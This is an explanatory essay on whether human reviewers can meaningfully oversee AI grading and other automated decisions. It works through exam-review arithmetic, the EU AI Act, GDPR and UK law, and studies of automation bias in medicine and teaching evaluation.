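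Yang and colleagues also report that the system cuts grading time by 65% on average. They estimate the remaining grading time by subtracting the time for answers that the AI graded both confidently and correctly from the time needed to grade every answer. In the example, that leaves the lecturer with 237 scripts to grade, the 200 uncertain ones and the 37 confident mistakes. But she can't tell those 37 from the 763 that the AI graded confidently and correctly. If she checked 40 of the 800 confident grades at random, she would find about two of the mistakes at best. The estimated saving is therefore too high for an instructor who also wants to correct the confident mistakes.

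AI can also select suspicious cases without scoring anyone's work. Staff at Golden West College in California used to spend 20 to 30 hours a week looking for fake applications designed to steal financial aid. The college now uses AI software to flag suspicious patterns, and faculty later report students who never respond or turn up, according to the Los Angeles Times. These reports can reveal fake students the software missed, but not real applicants the college wrongly turned away, because faculty report only on students who were admitted.

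### What 50 hours of review can buy

Suppose the lecturer has 50 hours for the 1,000 scripts. She can spend three minutes on each, or 15 minutes on each of 200 that the AI flags as uncertain. Three minutes is not much, given that Virginia Tech's readers average two minutes on an essay of at most 120 words.

Suppose also that the flags are quite good, and the 200 flagged scripts contain 56 of the 80 wrong marks, compared with about 16 in a random 200. The other 24 wrong marks go unreviewed, however carefully the reviewer checks the flagged scripts.

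Whether she should accept this depends on how much better she reads with more time. If she spends 15 minutes on each script and corrects 90% of the 56 errors she sees, she fixes about 50. To fix 50 by reading every script for three minutes, she would need to correct 63% of all 80 errors. That may be realistic for short calculations, where a wrong step is easy to see, but it's much less realistic for long essays, which she might not finish reading in three minutes.

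She can also introduce errors, and a full review gives her more chances to do so. There are 920 correct marks in the whole exam but only 144 among the flagged scripts. If she wrongly changes 5% of the correct marks she reviews, the two plans work out like this:

| | All 1,000 scripts, 3 minutes each | 200 flagged scripts, 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks she sees | 80 | 56 |
| Wrong marks she corrects | 50 | 50 |
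| Correct marks she spoils | 46 | 7 |
| Wrong marks that students receive | 76 | 37 |

In this example, reading every script takes 50 hours and leaves only four fewer wrong marks than no review. The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. She might spoil a larger share of the flagged marks, since those scripts are probably harder to judge. If she never spoiled a correct mark, both plans would leave 30 wrong marks.

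The routing plan is harder to defend to the 24 students whose wrong marks nobody checked. If the AI is confidently wrong about one type of answer, such as valid but unusual proofs, students who give such answers may never have their work read by a person unless they appeal. The university also couldn't honestly tell students that a lecturer reviews every mark, and by Baum and Laux's definition, 800 of them had no person in the loop.

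### Checks on a random sample

The lecturer could instead pick her 200 scripts at random. She would expect to find about 16 of the 80 errors and miss 64, so this is a poor way of correcting marks. But she can use it to estimate how many marks are wrong across the whole exam. If she finds 16 errors, her best estimate is an error rate of 8%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points, or between 46 and 114 wrong marks.

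She can't get that estimate from the flagged scripts. In the example, 28% of the flagged marks are wrong, compared with 3% of the others, so a lecturer who reads only flagged scripts could easily conclude that the AI is much worse than it is. She would also have no direct evidence about the 800 marks released without review.

A sample gives an accurate error rate only if the lecturer catches the errors in it. If she overlooks half of them, she will find eight and estimate an error rate of 4% when the rate in the sample is 8%. It helps if she marks the sampled scripts before seeing the AI's marks.

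The university needs to decide before the review what to do if the reviewer finds many errors, because the AI's marks are released by default. Suppose a reviewer checks a sample of 200 of an exam's 1,000 marks and finds 25 wrong. Without a rule, she may simply correct those 25 and release the other 800 marks, of which about 100 are probably wrong too. A rule might require people to re-mark the whole exam if more than 20 of the sampled marks are wrong.

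Sampling and routing also work together. Yang and colleagues expect instructors to verify a small portion of high-confidence grades, but don't say how to choose them. The lecturer could spend 40 hours on the 160 least certain scripts and the remaining ten on 40 scripts picked at random from the rest. If 3% of the unflagged marks were wrong, she would still have about a 30% chance of finding no errors among the 40, so a clean sample wouldn't show that every unflagged mark was correct. But if a fault had made 20% of those marks wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be less than one in 7,000, provided that she recognised the errors.

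## When human oversight is meaningful: conditions and legal requirements

Every design for reviewing AI marks depends on a person who can notice an error and will correct it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what that person needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

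- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and how to reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do and then carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

### Reviewers who meet some of the conditions

A lecturer might have full authority to change any mark but only three hours for 1,000 scripts. She would have causal power but lack epistemic access, because she couldn't find out which marks are wrong in 11 seconds per script. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure in extreme cases removes causal power too, for example if the option to overwrite an output disappears before the reviewer can use it.

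A teaching assistant might have the opposite problem. He reads every script carefully and finds 60 wrong marks, but the software only lets him leave comments, and nobody reads them before the marks go out. Sterz and colleagues call choices like his "pseudo-options". How much power a reviewer needs depends on the setting. A person working with a factory robot might need a stop button. Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough for someone reviewing an AI tool's recommendations to a university admissions committee to be able to disregard them and report problems to the provider.

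Another lecturer has the authority and the time, and she knows the AI often misgrades unusual proofs. But it's one in the morning, and after 300 scripts she is approving marks she would have questioned at noon. She lacks self-control, which here means more than willpower. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A university could create the same problem by asking one person to check hundreds of mostly correct marks in a row.

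Finally, a lecturer could have power, knowledge and self-control and still not want to correct the marks. If her department has a target pass rate, she may leave alone the marks that the AI set too high. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager must prevent unfairness but also invite only the candidates who look best. They also imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system, overrides high rankings of people of colour, and is more dangerous because he meets the other three conditions.

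Improving one condition can weaken another. If the university demands a written reason for every changed mark, the lecturer may read more carefully because she feels accountable. But she may also leave a mark she thinks is wrong because she isn't sure she could defend changing it. Sterz and colleagues raise both possibilities.

Their definition deliberately leaves open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", since the answer differs between a factory and an admissions office. That's reasonable, but it makes the definition hard to prove wrong. If a lecturer who seemed to meet every condition missed 60 of 80 errors, someone could still argue that her knowledge wasn't sufficient. So the conditions are more useful for planning a review than for judging whether it worked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge effectiveness by whether harms become less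 likely and less severe.

### Dividing the work between reviewers, technicians and compliance staff

One person will rarely meet all four conditions for every risk, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Applied to the exam, they would look like this:

- **Real-time oversight** is the lecturer's job. She corrects or blocks individual marks before they do harm.
- **Systemic oversight** belongs to technical staff or developers. They look at many marks together, and can retrain the system or change how people use it.
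- **Compliance oversight** belongs to someone who checks that the university follows the law and its contracts, and who can demand changes if it doesn't.

The layers matter most for errors that are hard to see in a single script, such as a bias against a valid but unusual style. A technician comparing 5,000 marks could see the pattern but may need the lecturer's knowledge of the subject to judge whether the style is valid. Both may lack the authority to suspend the system in the middle of the exam period. In a medical example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across reports, and a committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients.

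The layers are roles, and one person can fill several. A small college might make one lecturer responsible for using the system, correcting it and certifying that the college uses it lawfully, so she would be checking her own work.

Splitting the roles creates a different risk, that everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for writing down who does what and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise is evidence that the template helps people plan, but it didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors.

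Gaube and colleagues also set out three conditions for monitoring a system. The information has to be available to the reviewer, she has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. A grading system might record low confidence in a mark but never show this to the lecturer. It might display the warning in small grey type that she overlooks. Or she might see "medium confidence" and take it to mean "probably fine" when a third of such marks are wrong. Software with confidence labels makes the information available, but does not ensure that lecturers notice it or interpret it correctly.

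### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including the three university uses mentioned earlier: admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes, and the monitoring of tests for prohibited behaviour. The entry on learning outcomes includes systems whose results are used to steer a student's learning. A fourth entry covers systems that assess what level of education a person will receive or can access.

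The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover admissions and learning outcomes in separate sections. The admissions section gives the example of a system that evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores to determine who is eligible. An AI system that grades exams would normally fall under learning outcomes. Software that looks for AI writing in coursework is harder to classify, because the entry on prohibited behaviour covers only tests.

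Article 14 of the Act sets out the provider's duties. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

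- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. A university could apparently comply while releasing the AI's marks by default, if a suitable person could monitor and reverse them. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. That rule doesn't cover exam marks, so students can't infer from a university's compliance with Article 14 that anyone read their scripts.

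Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. A university must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A compliance guide for hospitals, *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), lists other duties that would also apply to universities, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping logs. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a system covered by Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them, so a university would have to tell students when AI helped to decide their marks, whether or not this made them trust the marks less.

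The duties match some of the four conditions better than others:

| Condition | A lecturer who lacks it | Closest duties in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can comment on marks but not change them | The provider must make overriding possible, and the university must give her authority |
| Epistemic access | Has 11 seconds per script | The provider must make the output interpretable, and the university must choose someone competent and trained |
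| Self-control | Is exhausted after 300 scripts | The provider must help her stay aware of automation bias, and the university must support her |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to protect the pass rate | None directly |

Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could reasonably include time, since training and authority are of little use to someone with 11 seconds per script. But a university that wanted to save money could read it more narrowly.

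### When the duties apply

Universities don't have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

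If a grading system is already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the duties will generally apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A private university could keep an old system for years without having to meet them. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. Public universities will need to know whether they count as public authorities, and every university with an older system will need to know which software updates count as significant design changes.

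Article 4, which already applies, requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of the staff who use their systems, taking into account the staff's training and the people the systems affect. Under the amended text, providers and deployers don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Official guidance remains incomplete. On 19 May 2026, the Commission presented draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and invited comments until 23 June. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's page *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for adopting them, and even the final version won't be binding. The Omnibus also provides for guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. These should matter more to a lecturer wondering how much time and support she can ask for.

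The Commission has also updated its guidance on the ethical use of AI in teaching, which covers human oversight. But Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes the guidance as non-binding help for teachers and school leaders, so universities can't treat it as an official interpretation of Article 26.

### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law already covers some of the same decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejection from a degree course would probably count as significant, but a mark for one piece of homework probably wouldn't. Exceptions apply, for example when the person gives explicit consent, but they can usually still ask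 for human intervention and contest the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a loophole. Suppose a university's AI scores 10,000 applicants and recommends rejecting 7,000. If the software sends the rejections by itself, Article 22 applies. But if an admissions officer clicks "confirm" on each rejection without reviewing it, the decisions are no longer solely automated under a literal reading, and the applicants lose their right to ask for human intervention.

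The EU's data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidelines finalised in 2018. They said an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The officer who only clicks "confirm" fails this test even if her contract gives her full authority.

It's much harder to show that a real officer only clicked. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law is still unclear about how much human involvement is enough, and that an outsider can rarely prove that a person really made the decision.

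In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to use a loophole in the rules on solely automated decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA supplied the score and a lender made the final decision, so both could argue that they had not made a solely automated decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

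According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the key question after SCHUFA is whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide differently. They also note that the Court considered the whole process of granting a loan, not only who was formally responsible.

On this reading, the university might have a legal problem if its officer confirmed 6,990 of the 7,000 recommended rejections. But the agreement rate alone wouldn't settle this. A court would want to know whether she had looked at the applications and could have decided differently. It's also less certain how the ruling applies to a score that a university calculates for itself, since SCHUFA supplied its scores to other companies.

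A university that complies with the AI Act could still break the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer meet their oversight duties and the reviewers know about automation bias. For example, training the admissions officer and warning her about over-reliance would satisfy part of the AI Act, but if she still followed the score, the score might count as the decision.

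### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 and is the source of the test quoted earlier, whether there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Under this test, the officer's 7,000 clicks wouldn't be enough by themselves. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't state what makes involvement meaningful, but the government can specify by regulation whether particular kinds of case qualify.

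In AI guidance that predates the 2025 Act, the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against other factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. Routinely applying the recommendation isn't enough. A lecturer who opens each script and approves the AI's mark without reading the script would fail this test, even if she recorded every approval.

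The 2025 Act also makes automation easier. An organisation can generally automate decisions that don't involve especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. But it must give the person affected information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

Oddly, a university that admits its decisions are automated must provide human intervention when an applicant requests it, while one that claims meaningful human involvement because it has a nominal reviewer might tell her she has no such right. She could complain to the regulator, but she would first need some reason to suspect that nobody had read her application.

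### Systems that escape the high-risk rules

The AI Act has a similar weakness. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. One ground covers systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions and aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".

For example, a company might sell a tool that compares a lecturer's finished marks with her past marking and flags any that look inconsistent. She might lower a flagged 68 to 62 without rereading the essay. The company could still say that the tool only supports her, because she decides what to do about each flag. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a supporting tool influential even if nobody intended it to be. If the company classes the tool as not high-risk, Article 14 doesn't apply,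 so the company has no duty under it to help her stay aware of that bias.

The provider makes this assessment itself, and no authority checks it before the system goes on sale. However, a system on the list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, and a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. These rules do little for a student whose university has bought a wrongly exempted tool unless an authority questions the exemption.

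### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware of bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Providers will want to know what being "aware" of automation bias means, because a breach of the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A provider might try to meet the duty with a pop-up saying that AI can make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier think that isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a lecturer can dismiss a pop-up without reading it.

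The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the university decides how many scripts the lecturer gets, which affects how tired she is when she reads them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26, which requires training and support, plausibly obliges deployers such as universities to address automation bias too. A university could dispute this because Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

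Their main objection is that a failure of oversight is hard to prove. If oversight has to be effective, a regulator could treat a biased decision as evidence that the provider or the university failed. Suppose the AI gives an essay 48, the lecturer approves it, and the student says it deserved 62. To show that the lecturer over-relied on the AI, the regulator first has to show that 48 was wrong, but two experienced examiners might give the essay 50 and 60. Even if both gave it 62, the lecturer may have read it carefully and made the same mistake as the AI independently. A single decision will therefore rarely show whether a lecturer over-relied on the AI.

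Fairness is even harder to judge. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider says that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The AI selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer might reasonably think that the numbers are too small to support any conclusion, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If people can't agree on whether the shortlist was unfair, they can't show that a reviewer who approved it was too deferential to the AI.

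Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias. They also worry about excessive suspicion. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not this opposite error, so providers have an incentive to make reviewers distrust the system. A lecturer who learns to doubt every mark the system gives could easily do more harm than good.

A regulator can test the review arrangement without settling what any particular student deserved. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest, for example, that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions. If a lecturer approved 1,000 long essays in three hours, according to the log, we can conclude that she didn't read them even if we don't know the right mark for any of them.

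For calculations with agreed solutions, the university could insert 20 scripts with deliberately wrong marks and count how many the lecturer corrects. Someone who normally catches 80% of such errors would catch ten or fewer only about 0.3% of the time, so a score of ten would be strong evidence of a problem. She might be poor at marking rather than too trusting of the AI. To find out, the university could ask similar lecturers to mark the same scripts without seeing the AI's marks.

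A university could test how much an AI's marks influence lecturers, even on essays with no agreed mark. It could randomly assign lecturers to two groups and show both the same essay, with an AI mark of 58 for one group and 68 for the other. If the second group's marks were much higher on average, the AI's mark must have influenced the lecturers. A small gap wouldn't prove bias, since it's sensible to give some weight to a system that is usually accurate. But a gap of nine marks, when the AI's marks differed by ten, would suggest that the lecturers were hardly using their own judgement.

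So proving automation bias doesn't always require knowing the right outcome, though the objection still applies to individual cases. These tests can show a regulator that an arrangement encourages over-reliance, but they can't show that a particular student got 48 because her lecturer deferred to the AI, even though she has the most reason to complain.

Testing is also expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect little support for requiring it of every high-risk system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests don't easily fit a requirement such as effective oversight. As a cheaper option, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards include a checklist of known causes and remedies, based on current research and verified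 by psychologists. A checklist would be easier to enforce, but a university could satisfy every item and still have a lecturer who corrects only eight of the 80 wrong marks.

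## Whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

A lecturer can have all the training, authority and time the law requires and still miss the AI's marking errors. The first premise in the case for human review is that she will notice and correct them. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer, but one recent experiment tested people with teaching experience.

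Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat review as signal detection, where the signal is a wrong mark. Correcting a wrong mark is a hit, leaving it unchanged is a miss, and changing a right mark is a false alarm. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong marks she corrects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right marks she changes.

Langer and colleagues distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error when she sees some evidence of it. Suppose two lecturers both feel slightly uneasy about an essay that the AI marked at 48. One changes the mark, but the other leaves it because she changes marks only when she is nearly certain they are wrong. They may be equally good at telling wrong marks from right ones, but the first will have more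 hits (wrong marks changed) and more false alarms (right marks changed).

A university that tells its lecturers to be more suspicious of the AI may change only their response bias (how readily they reject its output). To improve their sensitivity (how well they distinguish its errors from its correct output), the university has to give them better evidence or more time to use that evidence.

The same approach works for unfair outputs, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which changes count as hits.

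### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *p* be the share of the AI's marks that are wrong, *h* the lecturer's hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. If she always replaces a wrong mark with the right one, review removes *p* × *h* errors per script and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*. It therefore reduces the number of errors only when

*h* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

In the exam with 80 wrong marks out of 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.92 / 0.08, or 11.5. The lecturer must be more than 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong mark as a right one, or the students would be better off without her. If she corrects 60% of the wrong marks and changes 5% of the right ones, her ratio is 12, which is barely enough:

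| | Wrong marks before review | Corrected | Created | Wrong marks after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews all 1,000 scripts | 80 | 48 | 46 | 78 |
| She reviews only the 200 flagged scripts, which hold 56 errors | 80 | 33.6 | 7.2 | 53.6 |
| She reviews all 1,000 after the AI improves | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

She removes two errors by reading every script. She does much better by reading the flagged scripts, even if she reads them no more carefully, and leaves about 54 errors. Her ratio only has to exceed about 2.6 for these scripts, because 28% of the flagged marks are wrong.

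If a software update cuts the AI's errors to 20, the ratio she needs rises to 49. She reviews as well as she did the year before, but her review now almost triples the number of wrong marks. A university that bought a better grading system and kept the same review could easily make its students' marks less accurate.

The formula works only if she always finds the right mark. If a quarter of the wrong marks she changed were still wrong, she would correct 36 errors instead of 48, and 90 wrong marks would remain. But raising a 48 to 55 when the essay deserved 62 is an improvement that a simple count of errors does not show.

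Some errors also do more harm than others. If leaving one of the AI's errors uncorrected is *k* times as bad as introducing a new one, the lecturer's ratio only has to exceed (1 − *p*) / *kp*. In cancer screening, the AI's error may be a missed tumour and the reviewer's an unnecessary follow-up appointment, so *k* could be large, and a doctor who raises many false alarms might still do much more good than harm. For exam marks, *k* is probably close to 1.

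A low hit rate isn't always the sign of a bad reviewer, either. Suppose the lecturer's sensitivity stays the same and only her response bias changes. In the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that her impressions of right and wrong marks follow two bell curves of equal width, she would face these options:

| When she changes a mark | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong marks after review |
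|---|---|---|---|
| At the slightest doubt | 85% | 20% | 196 |
| When fairly sure | 60% | 5% | 78 |
| When nearly certain | 33% | 1% | 62 |

A lecturer with this level of sensitivity does the most good when she corrects only a third of the AI's errors, because trying to correct many more would give more students the wrong result. Students who hear that a lecturer reviews every mark probably expect her to correct far more.

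### A test with planted errors in teaching evaluation

Few studies report both rates. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports them for an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores.

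The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had changed its scores. Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors, but only 29% of the two-point errors.

If the lecturer reviewed the exam with these rates and changed every mark she disagreed with, she would correct about 35 wrong marks but make 92 right ones wrong, leaving 137 wrong marks. Reviewers with these rates would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

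However, disagreeing with the AI's score is different from changing one's own. Participants revised their own scores about as rarely after a planted error (21% of the time) as after a correct score (17%). When they did revise after a planted error, only 17% of the revisions moved towards the false score. But participants had already committed to a score before seeing the AI's, unlike a lecturer who sees the AI's mark first.

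The test was easier than real reviewing in some ways. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that participants could verify from the video itself, and they had altered 34 of the 120 scores, so errors were common. One video also contained a mistake they had not planted, which placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged it, but all 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so none would have corrected the mistake if the AI had missed it too. One participant said that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation.

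### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, they chose a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, after seeing a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

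When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience did far worse. The last column below applies their rates to the 40 test cases, on which someone who always followed the suggestion would have made 12 errors:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors expected in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
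| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

Only the very experienced radiologists corrected enough wrong suggestions, relative to the right ones they rejected, to reduce the errors, and only by half an error in 40. The other two groups corrected few of the wrong suggestions and rejected nearly a fifth of the right ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

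These figures compare how radiologists did with wrong suggestions and with right ones. They don't show how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that its readings affected no patient, and that it made far more errors (12 in 40) than systems in clinical use do. Radiologists might take more care with a real patient, but they might also be less alert to errors they rarely see. So although the experiment is good evidence that experts can follow bad advice, it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work.

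A smaller study in Sánchez's review did compare the same readers with and without AI prompts. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader detected 71% working alone but only 39% with the AI. The researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors, so the drop may not be the same size in ordinary screening.

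A lecturer could make the same kind of mistake if the AI's comments on an essay listed two faults and left out a third. She might check those two carefully and not look for others.

People also defer to advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the AI with a second examiner might therefore not solve the problem if the lecturer could still see the examiner's mark before choosing her own.

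### Explanations that did not protect clinicians

An explanation might help if reviewers follow wrong outputs because they can't see how the AI reached them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023).

According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Another six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

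Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased predictions. The explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the incorrect advice (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026, *From model failure to system harm*).

Unlike the mammography experiment, this one measured clinicians' unaided accuracy, so we can say that the biased predictions made them less accurate than they would have been with no prediction. The biased predictions reduced accuracy more than the others improved it, but clinicians would still gain on balance if fewer than about 28% of predictions were as misleading as the biased ones. The AI can therefore be useful overall even if its users remain bad at catching its errors.

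Sánchez offers a plausible reason for the failure. Many explanations come from a second method that only approximates the AI's calculation after the AI has made its prediction. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may increase a doctor's trust without helping her tell good predictions from bad ones.

The study is also limited because the clinicians read written cases rather than treating patients, and half of the AI predictions they saw were biased. It also tested explanations based on images. A grading system that quoted the line of the marking scheme behind each deduction might work better, because the lecturer could check that line against the script.

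### Language models in experiments and in clinics

Newer evidence on language models is similar. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wanted. For one group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions on three cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. The training therefore wasn't enough to remove the problem, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped.

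Sebin and Karaman Sebin report results from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used a language model with real patients. Reviewers later found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, or 7.8%, close to the error rate in the exam example. Of these, 67 reached the final documentation. If the clinicians deliberately kept out the other 48, they caught about 42%.

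A later trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the model. A patient could not tell from either result whether a clinician had corrected the errors in her own consultation, because a recommendation in a patient's notes may never be acted on, and a patient can recover despite bad advice.

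Clinicians seem to have done better with an older and simpler kind of automation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. The wrong diagnosis led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

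The difference may arise because a doctor can check a heart recording directly but has to redo much of the reasoning to check a long written recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. By that reasoning, a professor checking calculations in her own field should do much better than a teaching assistant checking essays outside their field.

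Outside an experiment, it is hard to measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch, because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. If the clinicians were right, the automated reviewer wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the sound ones. The study reports both figures without choosing between them.

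### Rare errors

Better AI makes errors rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which university students learned to tell cancerous white blood cells from healthy ones. The researchers told students what proportion of the images showed cancerous cells. When it was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the proportion rose, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

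A lecturer who reviews marks with an 8% error rate faces a similar problem to the students, although they weren't checking an AI's output. She expects most marks to be right, so she needs more evidence before she changes one. This may be rational, since the arithmetic of review also implies that she should be more reluctant to change marks when errors are rare. But the same reluctance does a lot of damage where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, as when checking for cancerous cells.

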